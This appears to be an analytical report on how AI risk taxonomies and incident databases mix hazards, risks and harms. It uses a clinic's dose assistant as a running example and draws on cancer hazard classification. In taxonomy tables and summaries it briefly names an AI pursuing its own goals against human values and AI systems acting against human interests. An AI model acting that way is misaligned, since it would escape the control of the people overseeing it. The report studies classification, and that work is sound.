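| Unit | Subdomains (some names shortened) | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Source or condition (6) | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Poor capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency | 22% |
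| Event or action (5) | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content; 3.1 False or misleading information; 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale; 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation; 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 29% |
| Harm (5) | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality; 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy; 6.2 Greater inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Devaluation of human effort; 6.6 Environmental harm | 14% |
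| Mixed (7) | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (event, harm); 2.1 Compromise of privacy (event, harm); 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks (source, event); 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm (event, harm); 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use (source, event); 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits (source, harm); 7.6 Multi-agent risks (source, event) | 34% |
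| None (1) | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Under 1% |

Slattery and colleagues write that the Domain Taxonomy captures "consequent harms", but only five of its 24 subdomains are purely harms. Under Guide 51's narrower definition of harm, only environmental harm would clearly remain in that group.

The mixed subdomains often join two units with "and". A security vulnerability can exist for years without an attack, and repairing it is a different task from defending against an attack. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers everything from a criminal's preparations to the deaths they might cause. AI welfare fits no category because its description begins with "ethical considerations" about how people treat AI systems that might be sentient. These are a topic for debate, although mistreating such a system could be a harm.

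The percentages are rough because entries don't always describe the same kind of thing as their heading. For example, the team's longer description of unfair discrimination runs from people's stereotypes, through training data and biased models, to refused loans and unjust arrests. An entry in that subdomain could describe any of these stages.

Dangerous capabilities, governance failure and environmental harm were the hardest to place.

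**Dangerous capabilities.** This heading describes a source, because a model can have the ability to help design a weapon without anyone ever using it. The MIT team reached a similar view while coding. It began with a single subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals, and split it in the last round because it combined what a system does with what it is able to do. The dangerous-capabilities subdomain probably still contains events, since the coders marked 70 per cent of its entries as intentional, which makes more sense for using an ability than for having one. Saeri and colleagues add that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, but the coders had to pick one.

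**Governance failure.** The short description describes a lasting condition, in which rules and oversight are inadequate and don't keep pace with AI. That makes governance failure a source in the table, although the word "failure" suggests an event, such as a regulator missing a warning. In the staircase example, weak regulation is more like a missing handrail than a loose tread, because it makes a fall harder to avoid but doesn't cause one. "Risk source", the wider term from the ISO 31000 family, therefore suits it better than "hazard". The repository's longer description, however, defines governance failure as the "risks and harms that arise" when institutions fall short, which would move the subdomain to another row.

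**Environmental harm.** The table follows this subdomain's name and counts it as a harm. Its description is about developing and operating AI systems that cause environmental harm, with the electricity use of data centres as an example. Using electricity is an activity, and the damage depends on how the electricity is generated. A data centre that runs on wind power and one that runs on coal may use the same amount and do very different damage. An entry that only says "high energy consumption" therefore describes a source of harm rather than a harm.

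### Hazards and harms in other lists

The taxonomy the MIT team started from already used several units of classification. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind first published it as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) and released a shorter version in 2022. The 2022 paper divides 20 risks among six areas. One is called "Information Hazards", three have "Harms" in their names, and one is "Malicious Uses".

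The labels "hazards" and "harms" don't mark different kinds of entry. "Information Hazards" includes leaking sensitive information, and "Misinformation Harms" includes spreading false information. Both are events in which a model releases information it should not. "Misinformation Harms" also includes causing material harm through false information, for instance in medicine, so it covers both an event and the damage that follows from it. The heading "Information Hazards" follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "information hazard" for true information whose spread can do harm. A leak of private data fits that meaning.

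Weidinger and colleagues made a distinction that the MIT taxonomies lack. They marked each of their 20 risks as "observed" or "anticipated", with ten of each. Readers can tell from these labels whether there was evidence that a problem had already occurred, but not whether an entry is a hazard or a harm.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts the prompts in its safety benchmark into twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. A violent crime is an act that injures someone, so it is not a hazard in Guide 51's sense. But the benchmark measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer, such as instructions for an attack. Each such answer is a hazardous event, and the model's tendency to give them is a hazard, like the dose assistant's tendency to give wrong doses. "Hazard" is therefore a reasonable word for what MLCommons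 wants to estimate, though it describes the category names poorly.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* uses the word in the same way. It defines hazard and harm separately, much as Guide 51 does, and counts language-model behaviours as hazards. However, its example about politics and short stories starts from the premise that someone has identified false information as a harm, then calls the false information a behaviour, which would make it a hazard under the paper's own definitions.

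NIST's AI Risk Management Framework combines the two meanings of risk. Its companion profile for generative AI, published in 2024, lists twelve risks of at least three kinds. Confabulation, the profile's term for false content that a model presents confidently, is an event. Environmental impacts are harms, or at least effects. Value chain and component integration, which concerns third-party data and software that a developer may not have checked properly, is a source of risk.

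IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue for companies that use AI, is longer and just as varied. It lists data bias, hallucination and impact on jobs as separate risks, although the first is a source, the second an event and the third a harm. IBM groups many entries by where they arise, for example in training data or in a model's output, which gives readers a rough idea of how early in the sequence a problem begins.

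Slattery and colleagues included versions of all four lists in the repository and recorded which subdomains each covers. The table below combines their coding with the sorting by unit.

| List | Source | Event | Harm | Mixed | Subdomains covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| NIST profile, 2024 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| MLCommons, 2025 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
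| IBM atlas, 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The figures count subdomains, so ten entries on the same subject count once. MLCommons has no pure sources, as one would expect from a benchmark that tests answers. IBM's entries are spread evenly across the units, perhaps because a company has to look for problems at every stage. The median document in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so two lists can look very different partly because they focus on different steps of the same sequence.

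### A list with a separate table for sources

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to separate risks from their causes in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 86 academic documents on large-scale dangers of AI and listed 13 types of systemic risk in one table and 50 sources of risk in another. They used the AI Act's definition of risk and defined a source as a "causal or contributing factor" to the harm.

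Most of the 50 sources fit that definition. They include biased training data, the opacity of AI models, competition between countries, and people's tendency to trust machines too much. This table also lists abilities such as persuading people or modifying pathogens. Uuk and colleagues therefore classify a model's ability to persuade as a source of risk, while the MIT team put such abilities among its risks.

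The distinction is unclear in a few entries. "Autonomy risk" and "Risks from network interconnectivity" have "risk" in their names, but their descriptions fit sources. "Exploitation in AI development" is about companies outsourcing work such as data labelling to low-income countries, which can perpetuate inequality, but the exploitation is already a harm to the workers.

The risk table is less consistent and mixes harms, events and sources. "Democracy" is the erosion of democratic processes and public trust, which is a harm. "Control" is about AI systems acting against human interests, which is an event. "Governance" is the difficulty of governing a complex and fast-changing technology, which is a source. The source table has a very similar entry, "Rapid development outpacing regulation". The "Security" risk includes arms races, while the source table lists geopolitical competition and dangerous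 development races.

The two tables are also not linked. Both are in alphabetical order, and although some descriptions of sources mention what they might lead to, no column shows which of the 13 risks each of the 50 sources contributes to. A company that finds "Algorithmic monoculture" in the second table has to work out for itself whether to worry about the economy, security or discrimination. The tables don't give probabilities or severities either. Uuk and colleagues say that they only document what the literature discusses, without judging how plausible it is. That is reasonable for a literature review, but it means that the 13 entries do not yet meet the definition of risk that the researchers adopted.

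### A list that starts with definitions

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) first defines hazard, risk and harm. Its definitions come from an international standard on ethics in system design and are close to those in Guide 51, except that harm means any loss or damage to people. The paper then examines 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving speech generators (AI systems that produce synthetic voices) and lists 31 specific harms.

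Many entries are harms by any definition, such as loss of income, property damage, bodily injury and psychological distress. Others are things that people do:

- "Impersonation" is pretending to be a specific person, for entertainment or fraud.
- "Data laundering" is collecting data without consent.
- "Collusion" is companies cooperating at the expense of individuals.

Any of these could harm someone, and some may violate a right even if nobody loses money. But an impersonation that the audience recognises as a joke might do no damage. "Threat of terrorism" departs most clearly from the definitions, because Hutiri and colleagues describe it as a "risk of unlawful use of violence" but include it in a list of harms.

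The most useful part of Hutiri and colleagues' work is how they connect the entries. They ask how each person came into contact with the technology, and distinguish people whose voices it copies, people who interact with it, people who suffer because of it and people it excludes. They also ask who was responsible and what that person wanted.

In the United States, anonymous callers have used synthetic voices to report false bomb threats so that armed police will rush to a school or someone's home, a practice known as swatting. The caller creates the voice, the police officer believes it, and the people inside, who never hear it, may be injured. Nearly all the taxonomies that do not draw on incidents would record only part of this, perhaps as "malicious use" or "bodily injury". Hutiri and colleagues distinguish the deception of the officer from the injury, and observe that a person can interact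 with a speech generator without being harmed by it. They use the word "deception" less clearly, since it also appears in their list as a harm to the mind.

Hutiri and colleagues' treatment of bank fraud shows why the definitions matter in coding real cases. In two of the 35 incidents, journalists cloned their own voices to show that criminals could get past the voice checks that banks and tax offices use. Hutiri and colleagues state that no harm occurred, yet they list both incidents as examples of "financial loss", which they define as the loss of money through someone else's wrongdoing. The journalists had demonstrated a hazard, the weakness of the voice checks, which a thief could have exploited to cause the harm of financial loss.

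## What goes wrong when a list mixes hazards, risks and harms?

Filing a harmless demonstration under "financial loss", as Hutiri and colleagues did, does little damage while people only read the list. Problems start when, for example, a company ranks the entries, adds up their scores, assigns a safeguard to each, or reports what share of them it has dealt with. These operations all depend on the entries being separate things of the same kind, and in a mixed list they often aren't.

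### Five injuries become fifteen

Suppose the clinic with the dose assistant keeps a register with three entries: "invented facts", "overreliance" and "injured patients". A safety officer estimates how many injuries each entry leads to in a year. Whenever a patient was injured, the assistant had invented a wrong dose and a clinician had trusted the answer too much.

| Entry | What it names | Injuries a year |
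|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | An event | 5 |
| Overreliance | A condition among staff | 5 |
| Injured patients | A harm | 5 |
| Total | | 15 |

Each estimate is correct, but only five patients were injured. The mistake is adding the estimates, which works only if no injury appears under two headings. The clinic could safely add up "nausea", "infection" and "stopped breathing" if it filed each patient under one main injury.

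The total also depends on how many headings the clinic uses. If it added "outdated drug data", "no source shown" and "tired staff", and all three played a part in every injury, the total would rise to 30. Another clinic with the same assistant and the same five injuries might use only one heading, "wrong dose advice", and report a total of five, which would make it look six times safer.

A wrong total can lead a manager to buy the wrong safety measure. Suppose a new checking system costs €60,000 a year and would prevent all five injuries. A manager who relies on the total of 15 would calculate a cost of €4,000 per injury avoided, when the true figure is €12,000. If a programme against falls costs €8,000 per injury avoided, the manager would choose the checking system even though the falls programme costs less per injury avoided.

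Deaths that statisticians attribute to different causes can overlap in the same way. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency published its verdict on processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates of yearly cancer deaths worldwide. Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* puts them at 34,000 from diets high in processed meat, about one million from tobacco, 600,000 from alcohol and more than 200,000 from air pollution. Smoking and drinking can both contribute to one person's throat cancer, so that death can count towards both figures. Each estimate is useful on its own, but adding them together can count the same person more than once.

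Keeping a list to a single unit, such as harms, reduces double counting but does not rule it out. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) set out to list only harms, not causes or risks. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, including "personal health deterioration" under the physical type and "damage to public health" under the societal type. They treat these two as distinct concepts, but note that if many individuals fall ill, public health probably suffers as well. Adding the two together therefore counts those people twice.

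### Ranking a cause against an outcome

The AI literature often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, according to Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf does not count how many papers mix the terms. The paper's definitions of hazard and risk are close to those in Guide 51. "Threat" comes from security, where it means an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

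Before ranking a hazard, someone has to add a severity and a likelihood. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model that generates biased text, which harms or benefits some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical", a level that covers discrimination or incitement that may injure several people, physically or mentally. The likelihood is "occasional", which means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or that the event occurs several times.

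Khlaaf's example, which is described as informal, does not specify what the likelihood refers to. Biased text is presumably much more common than injuries from biased text. A rater might combine the likelihood of the text with the severity of the injuries, and so describe a risk that does not exist. The dose assistant gives a wrong answer to 1 question in 1,000, but injures a patient only once in 40,000 questions. A register that combines "1 in 1,000" with "injury" overstates the risk by a factor of 40.

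This problem affects the order of entries in a mixed list. The clinic can rank its entries by frequency, which puts wrong answers first (200 a year against five injuries), or by severity, which puts injuries first. Neither order helps the clinic decide what to fix, because the injuries result from some of the wrong answers.

Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their expert survey by asking for the probability of harm from every subdomain, but the subdomains still overlap. Competition between AI companies could lead one of them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and the model could then cause a catastrophe. That catastrophe would count towards the experts' figures for both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. Adding the two percentages would count the same catastrophe twice, and the gap between them does not show which problem a government should tackle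 first.

### Cancer hazards that people read as risks

For decades, public health has had a list of hazards that many people mistake for a list of risks. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO agency that classified processed meat as a cause of cancer, sorts substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer in humans. Group 1 is for agents that cause cancer, Group 2A for those that probably do and Group 2B for those that possibly do. In late 2025, it placed the weedkillers atrazine and alachlor in Group 2A and the fungicide vinclozolin in Group 2B.

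*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, describes four steps in a risk assessment. Assessors identify the hazard, describe its effects, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into a risk. IARC does only the first step. It asks whether an agent can cause cancer under at least some circumstances, and does not consider how much of it people encounter. IARC (2025) acknowledges in its newsletter that the difference between identifying a hazard and assessing a risk "can be easily misunderstood".

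The best-known example is processed meat, which is in Group 1 of the IARC's classification of carcinogens, together with tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* states that this does not mean they are equally carcinogenic. *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, from The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health, reports that each 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18 per cent, while smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold.

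As a hypothetical example, if 50 in 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get colorectal cancer, then 59 in 1,000 people who eat 50 grams a day would get it. If 10 in 1,000 people who never smoke get lung cancer, then about 200 in 1,000 smokers would get it. Processed meat would add nine cancers per 1,000 people and smoking about 190, yet both are in Group 1 because there is convincing evidence that each causes cancer.

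The groups grade the strength of the evidence, although they look like a scale of danger. A weak cause of cancer that scientists have studied thoroughly can rank above a strong one with few studies. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* describes hazard identification as a choice between zero risk in all circumstances and some risk. Only the later assessment estimates the size of that risk. The paper's author, an epidemiologist, has found that scientists from different disciplines confuse the terms, as do lay people.

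A group with such varied members also lets a writer choose the impression that readers get. When IARC placed mobile phones in Group 2B, newspapers explained the group by naming other members of it. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics and risk, pointed out that phones sound dangerous next to DDT and exhaust fumes, and harmless next to coffee and talcum powder. The same can happen with AI lists. The twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile include both confabulation and help with chemical or biological weapons, so a journalist who calls confabulation one of the government's twelve AI risks could make it sound minor by mentioning a wrong date in an essay, or dangerous by mentioning nerve gas.

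Regulators have had to explain the difference between hazard and risk too. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. *What is the IARC?*, from Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, warns that this finding is not directly comparable with the risk assessments regulators complete before they register a product. It notes that red meat, very hot drinks and some shift work are in the same category. The warning about the comparison is fair, but two agencies can also disagree about the hazard itself if they weigh the studies differently.

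In May 2017 IARC's Governing Council encouraged a standard procedure for communicating about hazard identification and risk assessment (IARC, 2018). The 2025 newsletter article shows that the agency still found it necessary to explain the distinction. IARC has a written definition, a single unit and a published method. AI risk lists often have none of these, so their readers probably have more trouble telling hazards from risks.

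### Do readers notice the difference?

Studies of readers suggest that most people don't separate hazard from risk on their own. In a 2005–2006 project, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had researchers survey users of its website. BfR's *Evaluation on communication about the differences between "hazard" and "risk"* (2009) reports that the distinction hardly mattered to lay people unless someone drew their attention to it. These users were probably more interested in risk than most people, so the general public may notice the distinction even less.

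People who work with risk assessments aren't much better at distinguishing hazard from risk. In a second project, researchers asked experts from industry, public authorities, and environmental and consumer groups how they used the two words. BfR's *"Risk" or "hazard"?* (2010) reports that industry and campaign groups don't normally distinguish them. Some deliberately chose the word that would make a danger look small or large.

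Clearer labels help only to a limited extent. In *Framing effects in risk communication messages* (2020), Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues ran an online experiment with IARC's press release on mobile phones. One group read the original text, a second read a version with added passages presenting it as a risk assessment, and a third read a version with added passages presenting it as a hazard identification.

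With the added passages on hazard identification, fewer people in the third group mistook the release for a risk assessment. The second group's passages did not have this effect. All three groups still saw the phones as about equally risky. Across the groups, people who believed that IARC had identified a hazard saw less risk than those who believed it had assessed a risk.

This last finding does not prove that understanding the difference makes people less worried. Participants' existing ideas about the two words predicted their answers whichever version they read. Perhaps people who already thought phones were safe were also more likely to read the release as only a hazard finding. The experiment suggests that a sentence at the top of an AI list, such as "these are hazards, not risks", would correct how some readers understand the document without changing how they judge the dangers in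 it.

None of these studies is about AI. Confusion would be more likely with AI lists, because most people are less familiar with the dangers of AI than with those of toxic chemicals, and readers can rarely look up a separate risk assessment for comparison. However, this is an inference from other fields.

### Safeguards for the wrong step

Companies usually have to name a safeguard for each entry in a register, and the wording of the entry affects which safeguards they think of. If the entry is "injured patients", a clinic may write down emergency treatment, a complaints desk and insurance, which all take effect only after the injury. If the entry is "the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names", someone might think of changing how the assistant displays those names.

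Aviation defines a hazard as a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Standing water on a runway is a hazard under this definition, and an airport can drain it, but a runway overrun is not, because it is already an accident or incident. Similarly, an entry called "phenobarbital overdose" would not have helped anyone find the pharmacy label with the wrong strength that harmed the child with epilepsy.

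Using "threat" for "hazard" can also lead to spending on the wrong fixes. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which keeps hostile people or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. If the clinic files wrong doses under "threats", it may pay for stronger passwords and simulated attacks, which would make it harder for an intruder to alter the drug data. The assistant would still give its 200 wrong answers a year, because attackers don't cause them.

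Khlaaf also criticises AI researchers for borrowing methods from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component can fail. These methods suit parts that fail at random and at known rates. Software failures are systematic: they come from the design and can be removed only by changing the design or a similar factor. A hospital can protect patients from a broken pump by keeping a spare, but a spare copy of the dose assistant will tend to confuse the same two drugs as the original.

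A further mistake is to treat safeguards at different steps as if they prevented different injuries. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from AI systems' actions. In the clinic, "overreliance" would then call for training and "invented facts" for a technical standard. Both are reasonable. Suppose the standard halves the number of wrong answers, and the training halves the share that clinicians miss:

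- With the standard alone: 100 wrong answers × 1/20 missed × 1/2 = 2.5 injuries a year
- With training alone: 200 wrong answers × 1/40 missed × 1/2 = 2.5 injuries a year
- With both: 100 wrong answers × 1/40 missed × 1/2 = 1.25 injuries a year

With both measures in place, the clinic should still expect about one injury a year. The second measure prevents only half as many injuries as it would alone, because the first has already removed some of the errors it would have caught. A manager who credits each measure with preventing 2.5 of the five injuries would wrongly expect none to remain.

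### Coverage that depends on where the list cuts

Coverage is the share of known risks that a list includes or that a company has addressed. It also depends on how finely the list's writer divides a sequence of events. Three invented lists, measured against the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, illustrate this.

| List | Entries | Subdomains covered | Separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Errors on unusual questions; unexplained answers; wrong answers; too much trust in answers | 4 of 24 (17%) | 1 |
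| B | Wrong dose advice | 1 of 24 (4%) | 1 |
| C | Voice-cloning fraud; leaked patient records; pollution from data centres; job losses | 4 of 24 (17%) | 4 |

Lists A and B describe the same danger, but A appears to cover four times as much. A and C have the same score, although A describes one way a patient could get hurt and C describes four unrelated problems.

The published frameworks in the MIT repository cover between one and 20 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks are generally partial and may leave significant gaps in risk assessment. Some of these gaps must be real, since only 3 per cent of the frameworks include AI welfare and no other heading would cover concern for the AI systems themselves. Gaps in other subdomains are harder to judge. A framework without an entry on "overreliance" may leave out the problem entirely, or may cover it under medical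 errors.

The repository's figures on timing have a similar weakness. Few of the classified risks occur before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to released systems could hide dangers from development, and that the right balance between the two depends on evidence about frequency and severity. Part of the imbalance could also arise because some authors prefer to name the last step of a sequence.

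Companies can mislead themselves with the same arithmetic. Suppose the clinic's register contains the four entries of list A and a fifth for leaked patient records. Better checking by clinicians applies to the first four, so the clinic reports that it has addressed 80 per cent of its risks, even though it has done nothing about leaked records.

### Would two people sort an entry the same way?

Labelling each entry as a hazard, an event or a harm before doing any arithmetic could reduce these errors. The labels would be useful only if different people assigned them in much the same way, and there is limited evidence on whether they would.

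Slattery and colleagues recommend testing the MIT taxonomies with outside coders, but this has not yet been done. They also say that extracting and coding the entries in duplicate would reduce the risk of bias or error. Because the domains aren't mutually exclusive, a test would have to allow for two coders placing an entry under different headings and both being right.

Abercrombie and colleagues have done more testing. They worked with AIAAIC, which keeps a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI, algorithms and automation. Between February and April 2024, members of their working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 of these cases in nine rounds. For each case, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

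α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 entries into hazards, events and harms, use each label about equally often, and agree on 70. They disagree on 30 per cent of the entries, whereas chance alone would produce disagreement on about 67 per cent. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.67, or about 0.55, so 70 per cent agreement is much weaker than it sounds.

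The working group used low scores to find unclear definitions, which it then revised. This is a sensible way to improve a taxonomy, but the scores are a poor guide to how well people outside the group would apply it, because the annotators had spent months discussing the definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the taxonomy with outsiders.

Their annotators also had a slightly different task, which was to identify the harms in each case. They marked each harm as "actual" if public sources stated that it had occurred, or "potential" if the sources suggested that it was reasonably likely. This is close to the distinction between harm and risk. But some of the definitions describe conduct. Harm to human rights and civil liberties, for example, is defined as the "use or misuse of a technology system" in a way that compromises fundamental rights. One annotator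 could reasonably look for the misuse and another for what the victim lost.

### When a mixed list is good enough

For many purposes, how well a list is organized matters less than whether it is complete. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and they accept that the repository gives up some precision to be comprehensive. A team using a checklist considers whether each entry could be a problem in its own product. Two entries that lead to the same answer take the team a few extra minutes, but if an entry is missing, nobody may think of the problem until a patient is harmed.

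A mixed list can even be better at prompting questions than a list limited to one category. If the clinic's software engineers listed only hazards within the assistant, they might never discuss how clinicians check its answers when tired, which an entry for "overreliance" would prompt them to do. People can also work backwards from an entry that names a harm. "Loss of trust in doctors" might lead someone to ask what the clinic tells patients after it catches an error, a question that would not come from inspecting the software.

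IARC defends its hazard list on similar grounds. Identifying hazards ensures that health authorities recognise potential causes of cancer, and risk estimates then guide decisions such as exposure limits at work. A substance missing from the hazard list may never get a risk assessment.

The defence holds as long as people use the checklist to find problems. But Slattery and colleagues also suggest that organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. An auditor who counts the completed entries is again measuring coverage, and the clinic could complete several entries with one training course.

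## Must an AI incident involve harm?

Organisations that collect records of AI incidents disagree about whether to include events that hurt nobody, although these records should be easier to keep consistent than risk lists because every entry should describe something that happened. Aviation and workplace regulators disagree about this too, but people in each field can usually follow their own rules. A developer of advanced AI models that operates in both Europe and California has to apply two legal definitions to the same event, and public databases use others. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions require harm to have occurred, while broader ones also include events that could have caused it.

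### The main definitions

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has collected public reports since November 2020. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. Editors record what public sources allege and don't rule on every claim, so an entry does not prove that harm occurred. They don't count an event as an AI incident if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

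The database has a separate category, the "issue", for a harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed it because reports that didn't qualify as incidents were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of those reports concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could have argued that the system's mere existence already affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but human operators at the checkpoints might impose the same harms without it. By filing the reports as issues, the editors could keep them without deciding whether the system had already caused harm.

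McGregor and colleagues took the idea from computer security, where a public catalogue lists known software weaknesses so that a company can, for example, fix its web server before private data leaks. Guide 51 would class such a weakness as a hazard, but the database's wording is less clear. McGregor and colleagues define an issue as an "alleged harm" and also describe it as a risk of a harm event. Atherton and McGregor add hazards, vulnerabilities and recurring concerns. Because of the words "or be detected", an issue can also be a harm that has already happened without anyone noticing.

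The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm for an event to count as an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights, labour rights or intellectual property rights. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the paper calls it an AI hazard.

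AIAAIC, whose repository Abercrombie and colleagues used to test their taxonomy, counts potential as well as actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, under which an incident is a sudden "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" that has become public and has caused or might cause harm. A failure that a company keeps secret therefore becomes an incident only when someone reveals it.

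The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harms instead of incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses "harm event" for cases where harm definitely occurred, and "harm issue" for cases where it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent. The paper uses "AI harm" for both, so the term includes cases in which no harm occurred.

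| Source | Harm occurred | Harm nearly occurred | Harm could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Issue |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident, if it was public and disruptive | Not covered without an event |
| CSET | Harm event | Near miss, which is a kind of harm issue | Harm issue |

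### How the OECD made "hazard" an event

Under Guide 51, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and it exists even if nothing happens. The OECD's word "circumstance" leaves some room for a lasting condition of this kind, but Perset and Aranda's summary describes an AI hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. In their notes on the definition, they also include near misses and "AI-related risks" that could lead to incidents. They add that hazards can be elements of a system's design, training or operating context, which is close to Guide 51's meaning.

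Under the OECD's definition, an event, a risk and a source of harm can all be AI hazards. In the clinic with the dose assistant, the only hazard under Guide 51 would be the assistant's tendency to give wrong doses. The OECD's definition also covers each of the 195 wrong answers that injured nobody and, arguably, the risk of 1 in 40,000 per question.

Perset and Aranda also use "harm" as an umbrella term for potential and actual harm. One of their possible criteria for severity is a scale that rises from "hazard" through "incident" and "accident" to "catastrophe". This scale combines how bad a harm is with whether it has happened, so a hazard that could kill thousands of people ranks below an incident that left someone with a bruise. The OECD partly corrects for this with the category "serious AI hazard", which covers hazards that could lead to a death or a disaster.

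The OECD based these choices on a review of over 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023). The review found that nearly every incident definition started from harm, whether potential, actual or both. Perset and Aranda then linked potential harm to the word "hazard" and actual harm to "incident".

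The review only partly supports this link. It quotes Guide 51's definition of a hazard as a source, and it reports that in technical standards incidents "may or may not result in harm". It also quotes the IEC's electrotechnical dictionary, which calls an incident that caused harm an "accident" and one that did not a "near miss". The OECD had a reason to avoid "accident", which, as Perset and colleagues point out, can mislead when somebody causes harm on purpose, for example with a fake video. But once "incident" meant an event with harm, the OECD needed another word for events without it.

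The OECD's experts at first treated near misses as a separate category. In their example, a self-driving car on sale with known defects was a hazard. If the car failed to stop at an intersection, that was a near miss if nobody was hurt and an incident if it caused harm. These three categories match the older safety vocabulary well. The experts later moved near misses into hazards because they found it hard to judge objectively when an event had come close to causing an incident.

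Closeness is hard to judge, but the merger also removed the distinction between events and conditions, which is easy to make. A car driving through an intersection on a particular day is an event, while a defect that is there every day is a condition. We can tell them apart without judging how close the car came to a collision. The OECD could have separated events from conditions and left closeness out of the definition.

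### When does an error count as a near miss?

The AI Incident Database and CSET separate near misses, or near harms, from other potential harms. To tell them apart, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and whether something independent of the system prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. So is a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a criminal who used a cloned voice. If the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, that is usually not a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error.

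Hoffmann and Frase ask whether harm would have occurred without randomness, luck or an unusual intervention. They imagine a self-driving car that misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

- If the car hits a pedestrian, it is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If the intersection is empty, it is a harm issue without imminent harm.

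Both tests would classify the clinic's errors differently from the OECD's definition. Of the assistant's 200 wrong answers, clinicians caught 190, five reached patients without injuring them and five caused injuries. Under the OECD's definition, five were incidents and 195 were hazards. Under CSET's, there were five harm events, five near misses and probably 190 harm issues, because a routine check is not an unusual intervention. The AI Incident Database would probably include ten incidents, because Atherton and McGregor treat human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, which makes the clinicians' checks look more like a built-in safeguard than an outside factor.

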